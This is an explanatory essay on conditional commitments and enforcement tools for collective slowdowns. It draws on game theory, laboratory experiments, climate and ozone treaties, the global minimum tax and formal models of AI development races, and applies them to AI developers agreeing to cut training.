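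Two conditional promises can contradict each other. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes two shops that both advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements, because each price would have to be $50 below the other. Other pairs of promises allow more than one outcome. If two rivals each promise to do whatever the other does, they keep their promises whether both slow down or both race.

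### Promises that depend on other promises

Kalai and colleagues avoid the contradiction by using what they call commitment devices, promises that depend on the other side's promise instead of its eventual action. In one of their examples, each spouse in a divorce hires a lawyer. A tough lawyer always fights, while a flexible lawyer cooperates if the other lawyer is flexible and fights otherwise. Because the lawyers know each other's type, every pair of choices leads to a definite outcome. Hiring a flexible lawyer is weakly dominant, like promising in the four-firm example, and if both spouses do it, they settle.

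The general result is that every two-player game with a finite number of strategies has a set of devices whose Nash equilibria produce every pair of payoffs that is feasible and individually rational. A pair is feasible if the players could reach it by some combination of actions, including a joint lottery over several combinations. It is individually rational if each player gets at least what it could secure against an opponent trying to minimize its payoff. Each player can still act without a device.

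Suppose there are two firms, and each firm that slows bears a cost of 5 and gives both firms a benefit of 3. Each gets 1 if both slow and 0 if both race. If only one slows, it gets −2 and the other gets 3. Each firm can guarantee itself at least 0 by racing, so commitment devices can support a deal that gives each firm 1. They can also support 0 for both, or an uneven deal in which both firms slow with probability two thirds and otherwise only the second slows. The uneven deal gives the first firm about 1.67 and the second firm 0. The theorem shows that cooperation is possible without repeated play, but the firms still have to agree on which deal to make.

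All of this assumes that each device carries out its instructions without fail and can read the other. Kalai and colleagues treat devices as mathematical objects and leave open who would build them. They suggest that ordinary contracts come close to such devices where the law enforces the contracts and the parties can talk beforehand. Their method extends to more than two players, but the players who punish a deviation may then have to coordinate.

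In the preliminary draft *Commitment Design*, Xiong (2018) claims that a suitable protocol can always reach an efficient outcome, one in which nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off. When players have private information, however, conditional commitments can produce only outcomes in which no player gains by misreporting what it knows, according to *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013). This is a problem when a holdout exaggerates how much slowing down would hurt it. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* adds devices that disclose private information only if the other side's device meets a condition, and gives examples where this allows an efficient outcome that unconditional disclosure does not. For instance, a firm might open its accounts only to rivals that had committed to compensating a proven loss.

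### From schedules to obligations

Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023), in *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments (Track 2)*, propose a practical procedure called the Conditional Commitment Mechanism. They based it on the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, an agreement among US states on how to choose the president. Each member state passes a law promising its presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote, and these laws take effect only once the members together hold at least 270 of the 538 electors. The compact has one threshold and one action, whereas the mechanism lets each party write its own terms and offer several levels of action.

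Party *i* submits a function *c*ᵢ that gives the least it will do for every combination of actions by the others. The function may rise in steps or smoothly, but it must never fall as the others do more. This rule excludes, for example, a promise to race if a rival slows and to slow if it races. The mechanism then finds the largest set of actions *a* in which every party satisfies

*a*ᵢ ≤ *c*ᵢ(what the others do),

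so that nobody has to do more than its own schedule supports. Each party must then do at least its *a*ᵢ.

There is always a single largest set of actions that fits the schedules. If two sets both fit, giving each party the higher of its two levels of action also fits, because no schedule falls when the others do more. One way to find the largest set is to start with everybody's highest offer, lower any offer that the others' actions don't support, and repeat until nothing changes.

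Suppose three AI developers file these offers to cut their training:

| | Cuts by 20% if the others' cuts add up to at least | Cuts by 40% if the others' cuts add up to at least |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 points | 60 points |
| B | 10 points | 50 points |
| C | 40 points | 90 points |

1. All three start at 40. A and B each have 80 points from the others, which is enough. C also has 80 but needs 90, so it drops to 20.
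2. A and B now have 60 points each from the others, which still supports 40. C has 80, which supports 20. Nothing changes, so the obligations are 40, 40 and 20.

If C refuses to join, A and B start at 40, but each has only 40 points from the other, too little for its higher offer, so both drop to 20. Each then has 20 points from the other, which is enough to support its lower offer, so the lower offers stand. If A and B had filed only their higher offers, C's refusal would have cancelled both.

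The outcome is worse if A leaves instead. B and C first drop to 20 each, but C needs 40 points from the others, so it drops to 0, and then B does too. B's departure has the same effect. C's demanding terms give A and B a veto over C, even though C has no veto over them.

The surviving offers also weaken C's reason to join. Suppose each percentage point cut by any firm is worth 1 to each of the three firms, and each point C cuts costs it *c*. C gets 100 − 20*c* by joining and 40 by staying out, so it joins if *c* is below 3. If its refusal would cancel everything, it would join at any *c* below 5. A lower step therefore protects A and B from a firm that was never going to join, but may also lead a firm with a cost between 3 and 5 to stay out.

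Carelessly chosen conditions can recreate the veto. In an example from Heitzig and colleagues, country A offers 1 gigatonne of carbon cuts for every 2 gigatonnes cut worldwide, up to 10 a year. B, C and D each offer 8 if the worldwide cut reaches 30. Together they reach 34, so all four offers take effect. But if any one country stays out, the total is at most 26, short of the 30 required, and the others' offers fail as well. The countries could prevent this by adding smaller offers that need less from the rest.

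### What the mechanism requires

Heitzig had earlier proved that in games where, roughly, every party wants the others to do more and itself to do less, the strong Nash equilibria produce exactly the outcomes in the core of the original game. In a strong Nash equilibrium, no group of players can gain by changing their offers together. An outcome is in the core if no group could improve on it for all its members by acting on its own. Players who can talk beforehand should therefore be able to settle on an efficient deal at once.

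In practice, each parliament could pass its own offer into law, and the obligations would begin once enough matching laws existed. This would avoid the gap between signature and ratification, which was where Wilson's guarantee to France failed because the Senate never ratified it. A country could also amend its law alone, for example in a recession, and the others' obligations would adjust automatically. In the three-developer example, if B withdrew its offer of 40 but kept its offer of 20, the agreement would survive, but A would drop to 20 as well and the total cut would fall from 100 points to 60.

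Heitzig and colleagues acknowledge that countries which have already acted unconditionally would have less to offer, and that countries with faster legislatures might set the agenda. They assumed full compliance in their simulations. For real laws, they suggest that citizens or campaign groups could sue a government that failed to comply. Lawsuits might work for a published climate target, but they would be harder to bring over a training run that outsiders cannot see.

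Heitzig and colleagues entered the mechanism in the AI4ClimateCooperation challenge, a competition to design negotiation rules for simulated regions. Software agents representing the regions learn by trial and error in a model of the economy and climate. The researchers called their results in the full model "promising but mixed" and did not use them as evidence.

They did report results for a much simpler game with two players. Without negotiation, each player cuts emissions by 30 per cent and their combined payoff is 1.442. The combined payoff is highest, at 1.496, when each cuts by 60 per cent. The players can reach this outcome if both offer to cut by 60 per cent on condition that the average cut is 60 per cent. But the learning agents' combined payoff was only about 1.47, so they achieved roughly half of the possible gain.

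Heitzig and colleagues mostly blame the learning software that the organisers supplied, and simpler learning rules had reached the best outcome in earlier tests. One difficulty may also affect people. A generous offer brings no reward until somebody matches it, so a player that learns only from immediate results has little reason to make one. Agents also sometimes got stuck with cuts that were too large, because the mechanism always chooses the largest set that fits. To undo an excessive deal safely, a player has to add a smaller offer before withdrawing the larger one.

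### Groups of five in Heidelberg

In *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, Reischmann (2015) tested a simpler version with people. He recruited 195 participants, mostly students, at Heidelberg University and put them in groups of five that stayed together for 20 rounds. In each round, every player had 10 points to keep or put into a common project. Each contribution paid 6 points to every player, including the contributor, who therefore lost 4 points by contributing. But everyone got 30 points if all contributed and 10 if nobody did.

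In some groups, players chose whether to contribute. In the others, each player named a number from 0 to 5, meaning "I will contribute if at least this many others do". Choosing 5 was a refusal, since there were only four others. The computer then found the largest set of players whose conditions all held and made their contributions for them. Three players who chose 2 would all contribute even if the other two refused.

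| Contribution rate in rounds 11 to 20 | Conditional offers | Simple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains from the project, and all know it | 93% | 60% |
| Some players may gain nothing, and only they know it | 81% | 53% |

In the second version, each player had a one in five chance of gaining nothing from the project. Players who would gain nothing almost never contributed, and the contribution rates exclude them. The differences in both versions are very unlikely to be due to chance, even though only 8 groups in the first version and 12 in the second used conditional offers. Contributions fell over time when players made a simple choice, as they usually do in such experiments. With conditional offers, they fell only at the very end of the second version.

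A conditional offer lets a small group grow without risk to the newcomers. Suppose three players contribute and the other two refuse. Each refuser gets 28 points and would get 30 if all five contributed. Either refuser can safely offer to contribute only if the other four do. The first such offer changes nothing, but once both refusers have made it, all five players contribute.

The last free rider is harder to bring in. If four players contribute on condition that three others do, the fifth gets 34 points by refusing and only 30 by joining. The four could instead contribute only if all five do, but if the fifth still refused, they would each get 10 points rather than 24. Reischmann therefore predicted that groups would settle at four or five contributors. In the first version, every group using conditional offers had four or five contributors in each of the last four rounds.

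The second version was less successful. About three quarters of rounds had efficient outcomes, and contributions collapsed at the end. Reischmann suggests that some players tried to free ride after their group had reached a stable arrangement, and that this released everyone else from contributing. Reischmann and Oechssler (2018) published the experiment in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, with a proof that all stable outcomes are efficient if players make only offers that cannot leave them contributing and worse off than before. In the 2015 data, only about half of the offers passed a test of this kind, so the theory predicted the groups' stable outcomes better than the steps they took to reach them.

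### One number for everybody

Schedules become complicated when the parties differ. Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, compared three ways of negotiating. Their 500 participants in Munich met in groups of four, with new partners in each of five rounds. Most played a version in which group members had different budgets and gained different amounts from a common project. In each round, participants first chose whether to join the negotiation, then exchanged proposals for three minutes.

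In the first format, each participant committed only to its own contribution. In the second, the participants negotiated a list of everyone's contributions, and all of them had to accept the same list. In the third, each participant proposed a single minimum contribution for everyone, and the lowest proposal became binding on all.

| | Separate pledges | Negotiated list | One minimum for all |
|---|---|---|---|
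| Took part in the negotiation | 83% | 88% | 82% |
| Contributions when promises were binding | 45% | 48% | 83% |
| Contributions when promises were not binding | 34% | 34% | 52% |
| Contributions among identical parties, with binding promises | 41% | 58% | 57% |

Contributions are percentages of the level that was best for the group. The participation rates come from the version with unequal parties and binding promises. The negotiated list did badly because each participant had a veto and only 43 per cent of the talks ended in agreement. When a group agreed, its commitments averaged 87 per cent of the best level. When the parties were identical, an equal split was the obvious deal, and the list worked as well as the common minimum.

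The lowest-proposal rule is a simple matching schedule: each party does as much as the least ambitious participant, up to its own proposal. This makes a high proposal safe and gives the lowest proposer a reason to go higher. A participant who earns 0.4 points from each point in the project loses 0.6 by adding a point alone. If the other three must each add a point too, it earns 1.6 for the point it gives up. Separate pledges don't create this incentive, and in the model behind Harstad's *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* they bring no extra effort if the parties know everything about each other. Participants in Munich contributed more than that, but still too little.

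Some of the benefit remained when promises were not binding. Under the common minimum, participants without enforcement promised 78 per cent of the best level on average and delivered 52 per cent. The amount delivered was still slightly more than the other two formats achieved with enforcement.

The rule gives a veto to any participant who wants nothing to happen, because a proposal of zero binds everyone to zero. In Munich, every participant stood to gain from a high minimum once at least three had joined, so this rarely happened. Schmidt and Ockenfels warn that with 192 countries, some would always be unwilling, and suggest starting with a smaller group. AI developers would also have to choose one number that applies to everyone. An equal percentage cut in training is easy to state, but the leading developer might gladly accept a cut that a firm trying to catch up could not.

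### Whether an offer moves anyone

In the experiments with binding offers, everyone had to make some choice within the same system. Real conditional offers usually come from one party that hopes others will respond. In *Can conditional commitments break the climate change negotiations deadlock?*, Arild Underdal and co-authors estimated how emission cuts by one major economy affect the costs of the others. They found that any party's cuts make cuts cheaper for everybody else, so a conditional offer widens the range of deals that the parties might accept. But the savings alone seemed too small to change any country's policy much. Emissions trading could reduce total costs further but would also shift wealth between countries. Domestic politics also tended to give extra weight to powerful groups that would lose from stricter policy.

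*Climate Leadership by Conditional Commitments* (Helland, Hovi and Sælen, 2018) tested such offers in the laboratory with one leader and three followers. The experiment varied whether the leader's conditional promise was credible and how much the followers would gain if the leader kept it. Credibility and a large benefit to the followers could each raise contributions, but the effects were significant only when the leader did not gain disproportionately from the group's efforts. A leading AI company that offers to slow down if everybody does could therefore have trouble persuading followers, who may suspect it of trying to preserve its lead.

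Governments might also hope to win over the public abroad. Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023), in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, surveyed at least 1,000 people in each of ten high-emitting countries in October 2021. They first asked respondents what emissions cut their country should promise. Later they described another country's pledge, set at the respondent's own figure or up to 10 points above or below it, and asked again.

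Respondents raised the cut they wanted at home only when another country unconditionally pledged more than their own figure, and then only slightly. They wanted smaller cuts at home when the last 10 points of a foreign pledge were conditional than when a pledge of the same total size was unconditional. Whether the other country seemed similar to their own made no consistent difference. In a separate test, conditional pledges by poorer countries reduced support for sending them money, unless those countries also promised large unconditional cuts.

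People liked conditions better in their own country's pledges. Making the last 10 points of the cut conditional raised support by about 5 percentage points when the total cut was high, but reduced support when it was lower. Aklin and colleagues conclude that conditional pledges mainly appeal to audiences at home.

The survey may be an unfairly demanding test of conditional offers. Respondents read that a country would do more "if other countries agree to the same", which gave them little reason to think their own country's decision would trigger the extra cut. In Heidelberg, a player could see exactly how its choice would affect the others' contributions. The survey also measured public opinion, but Aklin and colleagues leave open the possibility that conditional offers are aimed at ministers or industry groups who follow negotiations closely.

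### Offers that nobody expects to keep

If a condition will never be met, the firm making the offer never has to act on it. A firm that would hate to slow down can then make the same offer as a firm that would be glad to, so observers can't tell from the offer which kind of firm made it. Worse, an audience may take the condition as a sign that the party doesn't care much about the goal, which Aklin and colleagues list among the possible reasons for a conditional pledge to backfire.

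How much an offer reveals depends on the chance that its maker will have to keep it. In the four-firm example, the firm with a cost of 9 loses 1 overall if all four slow. Suppose looking cooperative is worth 0.1 to that firm, and let *h* be the chance that the other three all make the same binding offer. Making the offer is then worth 0.1 − *h* on average, so the firm will bluff if *h* is below 10 per cent. Above that, only firms that would gain from the agreement make the offer, which makes it good evidence of willingness. If the offer isn't binding, a firm can bluff at any value of *h*.

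The usual reply is that conditional offers at least reveal who is blocking. Suppose, in the three-developer example, that A and B have filed their schedules and C has filed nothing. Anyone can work out that a 20 per cent cut by C would double the cuts A and B must make, so C can no longer say that its restraint would make no difference or that the others wouldn't follow.

This reply is most convincing when only one party is missing. If three of the four firms have made binding offers, *h* is 1 for the fourth. Its offer would bring the agreement into force, so it can't bluff, and its refusal plainly stops the others. When two parties are missing, each can use the other's absence as an excuse. Early offers are also the easiest to fake, because few others have signed. A party that wants to go first can make its offer more credible by adding a step it will take whatever the others do. In the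 surveys, the foreign pledges that moved opinion were unconditional.

The terms must also be precise, or the parties can blame each other, as the EU and Japan could after Copenhagen. Exposing a party works only if it minds being blamed. Japan refused the 14-inch gun limit in 1937 despite the prospect of standing alone.

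## Changing the incentives of a party that refuses

When the terms are fixed and a party still refuses, as Japan did in 1937, the others can pay it to join, penalise it for staying out, or go ahead without it. The right choice depends on what the holdout would lose by joining and whether the others can achieve anything without it.

### When a payment is worthwhile

In the four-firm example, the high-cost firm could demand payment for its consent if the agreement required unanimity. But if the other three will slow down anyway, the firm would need a payment of 7 to join, and they would not pay that much because its joining is worth only 6 to them.

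The same comparison works for other costs. A holdout whose cost of slowing is *c* gets 8 − *c* if it joins and 6 if it stays out, so it needs a payment of at least *c* − 2 to join. The others will pay up to 6, so a deal exists only if *c* is at most 8. One firm's slowing produces a total benefit of 8 across the four firms, so above that limit its joining is no longer worth the cost. Under unanimity, however, the other three would pay to bring in a firm with a cost as high as 17.

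With a weakest-link benefit, the result for the high-cost firm reverses, because the other three would not slow without it.

| | Additive benefit, the other three slow anyway | Weakest-link benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Holdout's payoff outside | 6 | 0 |
| Holdout's payoff inside, before any payment | −1 | −1 |
| Payment it needs | 7 | 1 |
| Most that the others would pay | 6 | 9 |
| Total for all four without it | 9 | 0 |
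| Total for all four with it | 8 | 8 |

In the weakest-link case, the three should agree on the payment to the holdout before they slow down. Once each has spent its 5 and can't get it back, the holdout's joining is worth the full 8 to each of them, so the holdout could ask for up to 24.

Payment is also possible in the additive case if the holdout is an ordinary firm with a cost of 5, because it needs 3 to join and the others would pay up to 6 in total. But if they pay 3, the holdout ends up with 6 and each of the others with 2, so every firm would still rather be the first to refuse.

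A holdout could also take the money and then race, so paying in instalments is safer. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* proposes a version of this in which countries pay into a common fund at the start and get refunds as they cut emissions. A country that leaves gives up its later refunds.

### The ozone treaty's trade ban

A penalty doesn't have to be imposed if the threat of it works. When the other three firms are slowing, an ordinary firm gains 3 by staying out and the high-cost firm gains 7. A penalty of 6, equal to the harm an outsider's racing does to the others, would bring in the ordinary firm and leave the high-cost one outside, which is the best result for the group. A penalty above 7 would also force in the high-cost firm, which would leave the group worse off.

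The best-known penalty for staying out of an environmental treaty is in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The original rules, in the UN Environment Programme's *Article 4*, required members to ban imports of the chemicals from non-members within a year of the protocol's entry into force. Members would later also have to ban exports of the chemicals to non-members and imports from them of products containing the chemicals.

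Members could exempt a non-member that complied fully with the protocol's limits and supplied data to prove it. A country could therefore avoid the penalty by making the cuts, even if it never signed. A later version of UNEP's *Article 4* also treats a member as a non-member for any chemical whose limits it has not accepted, so a country can't escape the ban by joining and then ignoring the amendments.

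Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that the threat to ban imports from outsiders was credible because members had their own reasons to carry it out. If only some countries restrict a chemical, production tends to move to the others, which economists call leakage. An import ban limits leakage and protects the members' manufacturers. According to Barrett, the threat was enough, so members never had to impose the restrictions.

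Barrett later modelled this, as described in lecture slides from Ruhr-Universität Bochum (2021). Under a ban, members and outsiders lose their trade with each other. Suppose there are ten countries, each gains 1 from trading with each of the others, and cutting the chemical costs a country 2 more than it gains from its own cut.

| Other countries that have joined | Loss from joining | Loss from staying out |
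|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 + 2 = 11 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 + 2 = 8 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 + 2 = 6 | 5 |
| 6 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 6 |
| 9 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 9 |

Every country would do better by staying out if there were no ban, but the ban makes joining the better choice once six others have joined. This turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which either every country joins or none does. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) reaches the same conclusion about linking trade to a shared benefit, and adds that this is the best case.

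A trade ban needs a large enough group to start it, and a participation threshold can delay the ban until that group has joined. The Montreal Protocol could enter into force only after ratification by at least eleven parties that together accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals in 1986. When the import ban took effect, outsiders therefore lost access to most of the market.

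China and India, which had large home markets and expected to need many more refrigerators, stayed out at first despite the threat. In 1990 the members agreed to create a Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay developing countries' costs of complying. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries also got easier limits at first, though they had to reach the same end point. Barrett reports that rich countries had paid $2.27 billion into the fund by July 2007. Every member of the United Nations has now joined the protocol.

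### Did cheap substitutes do the work?

An alternative explanation is that the ozone problem was easier to solve. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* notes that CFCs had reasonable substitutes, that there was a scientific consensus, and that people could easily understand the danger of skin cancer. It also cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's claim that the benefits exceeded the costs for most countries, and that some influential ones would have gained even by acting alone. A country that gains by acting alone has no reason to free ride and no need to make its cuts conditional on other countries joining.

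Barrett accepts much of this. He calls the starting conditions "unusually favourable", since substitutes were fairly cheap and the companies that made CFCs were the best placed to sell the replacements. But he thinks the problem looks easy only in hindsight. The treaty helped create the market for substitutes by closing the market for CFCs.

Cheap substitutes probably explain why the big producers were willing to start, but they explain less well why China and India waited until somebody else agreed to pay. Cheap substitutes also make the other tools work better, because a small payment or a mild threat is enough to persuade a country that would lose little by switching. It is hard to say how much the trade ban added, since a threat that never has to be carried out leaves little evidence.

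When a party would lose a lot by joining, the penalty for refusing must be severe, and Barrett warned that severe threats are harder to believe. He doubted that trade restrictions would work as well for climate change, partly because they might provoke retaliation. The global minimum tax ran into this problem.

### A holdout that can retaliate

Under the global minimum tax, large multinational companies should pay at least 15 per cent on their profits in each country where they operate. Suppose a company earns 100 in a country that taxes it only 5. Ignoring a deduction for staff and equipment, 10 is missing, and governments can collect it in this order:

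1. The country where the company earned the profit can charge a domestic top-up tax.
2. If it doesn't, the country where the parent company is based can collect the 10.
3. If neither does, a backstop called the undertaxed profits rule lets other countries where the company operates collect it.

A government that refused to take part could not protect its companies from the tax and would only hand the revenue to others. This looks like an even better penalty than Montreal's, because members make money by enforcing it.

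The United States objected to this feature. The presidential memorandum that ended American participation in the Amount A convention said that American companies might face "retaliatory international tax regimes" if their country did not comply (Federal Register, 2025). It also ordered the Treasury to draw up a list of "protective measures", according to Proskauer's *Trump administration disavows the OECD global tax deal*. Congress then considered a provision, section 899, that would have raised American taxes on companies and investors from countries whose taxes it judged unfair.

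On 28 June 2025 the G7 (2025), a group of seven large advanced economies, accepted that US-based companies should be fully exempt from both the parent-country charge and the backstop. It called the removal of section 899 "crucial to this overall understanding". Deloitte reported that Rachel Reeves, the British finance minister, welcomed talks without "the prospect of retaliatory taxation hanging over" them.

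The wider group of countries behind the tax put the exemption into effect in January 2026. Formally, it rewards equivalent conduct, as Montreal's exemption for complying non-members did. Under the OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026), companies qualify if they are based in a country whose own rules achieve a minimum level of tax at home and abroad. But Montreal required non-members to meet the same limits, whereas the American rules let a company average its foreign taxes across countries, so a high tax in one can make up for a low tax in another. According to Grant Thornton, the United States was the only country on the list of qualifying countries in January 2026.

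The FACT Coalition, which campaigns against tax avoidance, called the result a "regrettable setback" in *Under U.S. Pressure, OECD Agrees to Deal Allowing Continued Tax Abuse*. The pressure clearly mattered, given the timing and the G7's own words. But the United States already had its own minimum tax, which made the concession easier to defend.

American companies must still pay the domestic top-up taxes (EY, 2026). A country can charge these on profits earned in its own territory without other countries' co-operation, so they were the hardest part of the scheme for a holdout to undo. Other governments may ask for the same exemption as the United States in 2027 or 2028. By 2029 the members must review whether companies are moving their headquarters or profits to take advantage of it, and they have promised to act on any substantial risk.

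Even a large country can be vulnerable to penalties. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization ruled against them. Barrett describes how the EU prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as Florida citrus fruit, to begin less than a year before a presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the EU's were due to start. The WTO ruling entitled the EU to retaliate, and the United States valued its WTO membership. No comparable body could rule on the minimum tax dispute, so each side could present its own threat as a defence against the other's.

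The four-firm example gives a rough limit on when a penalty is worth using. When an outsider joins, the other three firms gain a total of 6. If the outsider can retaliate against their penalty with more than 6 in damage, they do better by dropping the penalty.

### Starting with a few large members

If the others can neither pay nor penalise the holdout, they may still be able to start without it and make joining more attractive over time. *The Club Approach* (Hovi, Sprinz and colleagues, 2017) simulates how a climate club might grow this way, using a model with 141 actors (the EU counts as one). Each member spends at least 1 per cent of its national income on cutting emissions. The founders join out of conviction, though they leave if the club makes them worse off than having no club. The other actors join only if they benefit from doing so.

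The benefit to the climate is additive, so a club that covers half the world's emissions achieves half of what a worldwide club would. The model adds two inducements to join. Members may trade with each other on better terms, which is worth more as larger economies join. They may also commit to cutting emissions further if a particular outsider joins.

The simulations used different founders, including the United States, the EU and China, separately and together, and the thirty countries most vulnerable to climate change. The first column of the table shows how much the trade terms would add to each member's income if the club included only the EU and the United States.

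| Value of the trade terms | Without conditional commitments | With conditional commitments |
|---|---|---|
| None | No club attracts anyone | China joins a club of the EU and the United States, or of the vulnerable thirty |
| About 0.3% of income | China joins every club that others start | India or the United States also joins, except where China is the founder |
| About 0.6% | The EU attracts China, India and Indonesia; the United States attracts China and India | Clubs cover about 80% of world emissions |
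| About 0.75% | Everyone joins, unless the founder is China alone or the vulnerable thirty | Everyone joins |

Conditional commitments did little without the trade terms, because a country that stays out still gets most of the benefit of the members' cuts. When the two were combined, each country that joined made the trade terms more valuable to the next, and the extra cuts were enough to bring in countries that were nearly willing to join.

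A refusal cancels only the extra cuts, as with the EU's climate offer. The commitments in effect reward parties for joining by cutting emissions, but non-members benefit from those cuts too.

The results are probably too optimistic. Published estimates for a real transatlantic trade deal suggest gains of 0.2 to 0.5 per cent, so only the smaller inducement is realistic. The model also assumes that everyone keeps their promises and that production does not move to outsiders. If the club prevents only half as much damage, there is little co-operation in the model unless the trade terms are very generous. China's past military disputes with the United States and India also make some deals harder. Hovi and colleagues cite a review of seventeen existing climate clubs, which found them to be little more than places to talk. Clubs of this kind also do not help with a weakest-link danger.

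### Tools for firms and tools for states

Companies can use some of these tools themselves. Willing AI developers could give a holdout money or computing power, as far as competition law allows. They could also start without it, share safety research or other benefits only among members, and offer to slow further if it joins. Their penalties are weaker. A single developer can stop selling to a rival or licensing technology to it, but a joint boycott could be illegal. If the three willing firms threaten to race again, they also hurt themselves.

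Only states can ban imports, restrict exports, tax an outsider's profits or fine a company that refuses. They can also make restraint a legal duty for companies under their control, as some proposed AI legislation aims to do. A foreign developer may be outside their jurisdiction, and if its government is as powerful as the US government, which backed American multinationals in 2025, that government may be able to negotiate an exemption.

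## Models of an AI race in which firms can slow down

In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published *Racing to the Precipice*, an early formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team decides once how much safety to sacrifice for speed, and the winner's level of safety determines the chance of a disaster that harms everyone. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, credit the model with first formalising the "race to the bottom" in AI and with showing that disaster can become more likely when teams know more about each other's progress. Because each team chooses only once, it can't slow down after seeing a rival do so, or speed up again after learning that the rival was cheating.

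### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any moment and see at once what the other is doing. A firm's speed lies between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past speeds, so if time runs in years, one unit is what a firm gains in a year of racing. The other quantities are:

- *g*, between 0 and 1, is the speed at which a safety threshold rises. The threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with.
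- *D* is the distance of the more capable firm above that threshold.
- λ is the hazard, the rate at which disaster arrives. It is zero unless *D* is positive, and above the threshold it stays level or rises as *D* grows. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good.
- α is the rate at which a firm's own capability raises its profit, and β, which is smaller, is the rate at which its rival's capability lowers it. A firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns e^(α*A* − β*B*).
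- *r* is the discount rate, which must exceed α − β.

A firm that follows the racing strategy always develops at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind also races until it catches up, while the firm in front calculates how long to keep racing before waiting for its rival or for safety to catch up. Once both firms are at the threshold, they move along it at speed *g*. If they are level with each other but slightly above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up. If they are far above it, they race.

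### What pacing is worth

Start both firms at the safety threshold and count payoffs in multiples of current yearly profit. If both pace, profit grows at the rate *g*(α − β) and there is no risk, so the stream of future profit is worth

*P* = 1/[*r* − *g*(α − β)].

If both race, profit grows faster, at α − β, but the firms pull away from safety at speed 1 − *g*. Let Λ(*t*) be the total hazard they have faced by time *t*. Their payoff is

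*R* = ∫ e^(−(*r* − α + β)*t* − Λ(*t*)) d*t*, with *t* running from 0 to infinity.

If the hazard is a constant λ everywhere above the threshold, this becomes *R* = 1/[*r* − (α − β) + λ], so the hazard acts like extra discounting. For a hazard that rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh define the effective hazard, λ*, as the constant hazard that would give the same *R*. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if the denominator of *P* is no larger than that of *R*:

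*r* − *g*(α − β) ≤ *r* − (α − β) + λ*, which simplifies to λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth each firm gives up when both pace. With *g* = 0.5, α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, it is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so both firms do better by pacing if the effective hazard from racing is above 5 per cent a year.

Below 5 per cent, pacing cannot last. Either firm can guarantee itself at least *R* by racing forever, because its rival can never be further ahead than if both had raced. Both firms would rather race together than pace together, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to pace only if the rival does can't help, because the rival's racing isn't what keeps each firm from slowing down. The firms in the model count only their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms also counted the harm to everyone else.

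### Why both outcomes can last at middling risk

A second cutoff, (1 − *g*)α, applies to a firm that slows down alone. If a firm is slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens, it gives up (1 − *g*)α of profit growth by slowing from 1 to *g*, which is 15 per cent a year in the example, and avoids the hazard for as long as it stays ahead. When both firms slow, each also gains (1 − *g*)β, or 10 per cent a year, from the other's restraint, so the hazard needs to exceed only 5 per cent for slowing to be worthwhile.

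With a discount rate of 0.15 and a constant hazard above the threshold, the payoffs are:

| Hazard per year | Both pace | Both race | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10 | 12.5 | Racing only |
| 10% | 10 | 6.7 | Racing and pacing |
| 20% | 10 | 4 | Pacing only |

At a hazard of 10 per cent, the firms are in an assurance game, because slowing together is worthwhile above 5 per cent but slowing alone is worthwhile only above 15 per cent. If the two firms are level, slowing alone would not even reduce the danger, because the rival would take the lead and keep advancing the frontier. A conditional promise helps most in this case, since it only has to change what each firm expects the other to do.

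In this middle range, each firm can keep the other pacing by threatening to race forever if the other ever stops. The threat is credible because a firm prefers to race when its rival is racing. The same threat was hard to believe in the four-firm example because the three remaining firms would have preferred to carry on without the one that left.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier. With *g* = 0.9, the two cutoffs fall to 1 and 3 per cent, because firms then give up little growth by keeping level with safety. Pacing is harder for firms that start late and have already overshot the threshold. At a hazard of 10 per cent, they will pause if safety can catch up within about 3.2 years. If it would take longer, they race, because they would give up too much growth by waiting and would remain exposed to the hazard in the meantime.

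### Hidden models and slow detection

Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that keep each new model hidden for a fixed time *L* before deploying it. A firm can then race in secret for *L* years and build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which its rival cannot close by racing afterwards. In the example with a 10 per cent hazard, secret racing is worth 20 − 13.3e^(−0.05*L*). This is 6.7 with no lag and rises to 10, the value of pacing, at a lag of about 5.8 years. With longer lags, secret racing is worth more than pacing. At a 6 per cent hazard, this happens once the lag exceeds about one year, and at exactly 5 per cent it happens with any lag. At 15 per cent or above, secret racing is never worth more than pacing, however long the lag.

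The lengths of these lags depend on illustrative numbers, but secrecy does the most damage where pacing is only slightly better than racing. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a model earns money and creates danger only once it is deployed. This assumption fails if a developer uses hidden models to speed up its own research or loses control of one before release, so pacing may be more fragile than the figures suggest.

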